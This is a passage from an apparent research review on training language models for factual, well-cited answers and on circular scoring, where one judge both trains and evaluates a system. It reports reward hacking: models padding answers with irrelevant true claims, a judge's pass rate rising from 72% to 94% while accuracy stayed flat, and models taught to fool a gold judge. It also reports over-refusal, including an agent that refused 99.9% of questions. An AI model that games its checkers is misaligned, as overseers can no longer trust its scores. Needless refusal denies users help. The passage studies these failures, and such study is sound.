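The most common remedy is to reward other qualities as well. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for factual precision, measured with VeriScore, which extracts an answer's claims and checks them against web searches. They tested adding a reward for detail, based on the number of supported claims, and a reward for relevance, based on whether a language model judged the answer better than a reference model's. The last column below shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

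| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that led to the highest precision also produced the answers with the lowest win rate when GPT-4o was the judge. The model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance reward fixed most of this and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The training reward and the precision figures both came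 from VeriScore, although with different underlying models, so the win rates are the more independent evidence.

The size of these gains is uncertain. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the same method for a tenth of the published number of steps, precision on biographies rose by only about one point, and the number of supported claims fell. Irrelevant claims also need to be measured in the untrained model for comparison. In the same study, removing them lowered precision on biographies by 4.1 points for the trained model and 6.8 points for the untrained one.

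*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds two other safeguards, a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty discourages padding, but it would not stop a model from saying too little.

Pham and colleagues changed what earns the reward. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence no credit if it is copied or vacuous. Otherwise, if the checker's probability of support is $p$, the credit is

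$$
\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right),
$$

which is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The first sentence of the lighthouse answer repeats passage A word for word, so it would earn nothing. ASC also compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the question, so that a copied sentence does not benefit from being in a good answer.

In the median case across four models and five datasets, ASC cut the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Its average training reward was 90.6%, lower than the 92.7% from GRPO with the drift penalty, but two LLM judges preferred its answers.

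Human annotators confirmed that training reduced the share of unsupported sentences on ELI5, from 33.2% for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B model to 24.8% for the trained one. Three automatic evaluators not used in training measured drops of 8 to 12 points in the error rate of self-written sentences. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of answers, people preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

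ASC gives no credit for refusing, so its models also answer some questions that can't be answered from the passages. But rewarding refusals can easily make a model refuse too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, and it refused 99.9% of questions. They then lowered the refusal reward on questions where the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly was higher, and also lowered it when the agent refused too often. When they used this reward to train a model that had already learned to search, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

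## Controlled demonstrations of circular scoring in related tasks

Researchers have deliberately built circular evaluations in search, report writing, mathematics and general chat, then compared the scores with human judgments or a trusted reference. In most experiments, the judge used both to improve and to score a system overstated the results, even when it had actually improved the system. It inflated scores little or not at all mainly when the systems made few mistakes for it to miss. None of the experiments trained a model on a citation checker's verdicts, so each applies to citation training only to the extent that its set-up is similar.

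### Reranking search results with UMBRELA

UMBRELA is an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. TREC, a long-running series of shared tasks for search systems, used UMBRELA in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where human assessors also graded documents. Dietz and colleagues took the top 60 systems from that track and re-sorted each system's results by the official UMBRELA grades, breaking ties with the system's own scores.

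They scored the results with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). This measure adds up the relevance grades of the returned documents, gives more weight to those near the top, and divides by the total for the best possible ordering. If a query has only one relevant document, a system scores 1 for placing it first and 0.5 for placing it third. The re-sorting improved the results when they were scored with the human grades.

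The researchers then ranked the systems by UMBRELA's grades and by the human grades, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.84 for the original systems and 0.63 for the re-sorted ones. Sixty systems make 1,770 pairs, so the number of pairs ordered differently by UMBRELA's grades and the human grades rose from about 140 to about 320.

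Among the top 20 re-sorted systems, tau was only 0.44, but circularity probably explains little of that low figure. An earlier analysis of the same track, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), found a tau of 0.51 among the top 20 original systems, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DoGMaTiQ*. Good systems score close together, so small errors can change their order. Re-sorting every system by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, which could lower tau even if UMBRELA had no bias.

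The gap in scores described earlier is stronger evidence of inflation. Twelve re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. A milder case occurred in the competition itself, where one original system that used an LLM evaluator internally was an outlier, scoring 0.81 by UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 by human grades.

This is an extreme form of circularity because UMBRELA's own grades for the test queries set the order of the results. A system whose results follow those grades can lose UMBRELA points only by failing to retrieve a relevant document. A citation model trained on TRUE's verdicts isn't trained on those for the test answers, so TRUE's mistakes inflate the model's gain only if it has learned to write the kinds of statements that trigger them. The closest equivalent in citation research is Gao and colleagues' test of choosing the best of four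 drafts, where the automatic score on ASQA rose about twice as much as the human score. But citation training is riskier in one respect, because a language model can change its wording to raise the checker's score, while a reranker can only reorder existing documents.

### Filtering citations with the judge's own check

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on citations. The system tested, Crucible, writes reports with citations, drawing on a collection of foreign-language documents. An LLM judge called Auto-ARGUE scores the reports, partly by deciding whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it. The researchers built this citation check into Crucible, using the judge's prompt and Llama model, and deleted the sentences that failed. On 19 report requests, Auto-ARGUE's score for citation support rose by 18–20% relative to its original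 value.

In a 2025 TREC track, the same filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 according to Auto-ARGUE, and the group's methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different track that year, human annotators gave the group's methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. Auto-ARGUE's scores no longer distinguished the methods, although the human scores still did. The tracks had different questions and measures, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.80 is not an estimate of inflation.

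A filter like this can produce a real improvement that the checker's score overstates. Suppose a checker has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2. If it gives a score of 83%, 90% of the citations actually support their sentences. Deleting everything the checker rejects raises that share to 98%, a real gain of eight points. The checker's own score rises to 100%, a gain of 17 points.

*Insider Knowledge* provides little human evidence on quality. The researchers read two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with several kinds of inside knowledge, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One researcher found the second report's citations more faithful, and the paper recommends the citation filter for future systems.

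The second version also had access to the assessors' list of questions that a good report should answer. With that list and the filters, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all of Auto-ARGUE's measures. People wrote the list without help from a language model, yet the basic system guessed at least one of the questions without seeing the list. A standard written by people can therefore also leak into a system if a model can predict it.

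Crucible filters its finished text and does no training, but training can achieve much of the same effect, as START's rising pass rate under TRUE showed.

### Whether a different model family protects an evaluation

*DoGMaTiQ* is a method for writing those lists of questions automatically. Li and colleagues tested it on 59 systems from a 2025 TREC track, ten of which used Crucible with a Llama model. They had either Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions, scored every system on how many it answered, and compared the resulting rankings with two reference rankings based on questions written by people. Auto-ARGUE decided which questions each report answered for one reference, and people decided for the other. The table gives Kendall's tau.

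| Reference ranking | Llama's questions | Claude's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARGUE decides, 59 systems | 0.319 | 0.734 |
| Auto-ARGUE decides, one system per team | 0.485 | 0.748 |
| People decide | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| People decide, more weight on the top ranks | 0.287 | 0.383 |

The first row seems to show that switching to another model family protects the evaluation. Li and colleagues found that Llama's questions inflated the ten Crucible systems' scores, and they attribute most of the low agreement to circularity.

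The experiment cannot separate the effect of model family from that of question quality. Li and colleagues noticed that Llama's questions were less tailored to the person requesting the report. In the second row, taking one system per team probably removed most of the Crucible systems, but Claude's questions still did much better. Nobody ran Crucible with Claude, and the researchers expect that doing so would have inflated scores under Claude's questions as well.

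When people decided which questions the reports answered, the two sets of questions agreed with them equally well overall, and Claude's did better only near the top of the ranking. This modestly supports scoring with a different model family, consistent with the research on preference leakage. The result concerns what reports cover, not whether their citations support them.

### Reward-model over-optimization

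Controlled experiments on training against an imperfect judge began with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a design that later experiments followed, with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

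They described the gold score as a function of how far optimization had moved the model from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the two models, the gold gain from reinforcement learning follows

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),
$$

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain is back to zero at $e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. Beyond that point the model is worse than before training, although the proxy may still report progress. A high proxy score alone cannot show which side of the peak a model is on.

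The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so its main benefit is probably to stop the model from moving as far. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits over-optimization in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. This makes the result more relevant to citation training, where DPO on preference pairs is common. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization.

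More training data for the proxy moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gold gain in a simplified model where the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution:

$$
\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .
$$

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best.

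Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

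The numbers do not transfer to citation checkers, which usually learn from labelled pairs of texts instead of comparisons between answers. But a checker's training data probably still limit how much optimization it can usefully guide, and TRUE was trained on existing datasets that were not made for long cited answers. No human ratings from successive stages of training have been published for any of the seven citation methods compared earlier, so nobody knows where the peak lies for them or whether training has reached it. The nearest example of a decline is SelfCite, which lost almost all of its gain when trained on more examples.

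### Training against LLM judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-standard design with LLM judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge. The researchers fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three language models against them. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

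How well a judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand did not predict the result of training against it. One judge, which scored without reasoning but had a list of criteria for each prompt, had an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A smaller judge that reasoned before scoring reached 0.89. The gold judge's scores eventually fell for models trained against the first judge and rose for models trained against the second. Even that rise was misleading, because this is the experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey where training also taught models to fool the gold judge.

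Zhou's experiment has a firmer reference standard because each arithmetic problem has one correct answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained with DPO on the answers it accepted and rejected. The instructions left it little room to show its working, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. This result almost exactly matches the earlier hypothetical case in which only the false-pass rate rises.

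Zhou also scored the same answers with judges that were not used in training. The table shows how these judges' false-pass rates changed between the two rounds in one run. The last column shows the gain each judge would have measured, calculated from Zhou's published rates with the formula for the measured score.

| Judge | False-pass rate, first round | False-pass rate, second round | Measured gain |
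|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% | 20 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points |
| Three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 7 points |

Scores from every judge would have shown an improvement, although accuracy had not improved. Scoring with the larger model from the same family removed only a quarter of the false gain. Using Llama removed three quarters, but using Gemma, which also comes from a different company, removed less than half. A held-out checker's scores can therefore show a gain that is entirely false, and its model family alone is not enough to determine how far to trust it.

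A control run confirmed that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's score and the truth stayed about the same and accuracy rose by three points. Inflation did not always occur. With Gemma as both the model and the judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

The size of the judge's error also depended on how often the model was wrong. When the Qwen3 model could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the judge overstated its accuracy after training by only nine points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% accuracy, and the judge's score was four points too low.

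*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* found the same dependence in programming. A search repeatedly generated programs and kept those that scored best on a mix of visible tests and an LLM judge's assessment. On one of four tasks, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another got high scores but failed hidden tests. On two others, the model wrote correct programs from the start, and no gap appeared between scores and hidden test results. The study is small, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

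In the same study, a cheaper judge made far fewer mistakes on the task that had misled the stronger one. Only four of 96 programs received high scores from it but failed the hidden tests. When each judge was asked to solve the task, the cheaper one succeeded in all three attempts and the stronger one in one of three. This suggests choosing a citation checker by testing it on the kinds of statements the model is likely to write, rather than by its size or average accuracy.

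Citation training probably carries less risk than Zhou's main experiment, because a citation checker can read the source, while Zhou's judges had no correct answer to compare with. To rank settings by risk before training, Zhou proposes multiplying the judge's false-pass rate by the share of wrong answers. The arithmetic experiment scores 0.51. With the error rates from Gao and colleagues' human evaluation, TRUE scores 0.08, or about 0.14 if only 20% of the starting model's statements are supported.
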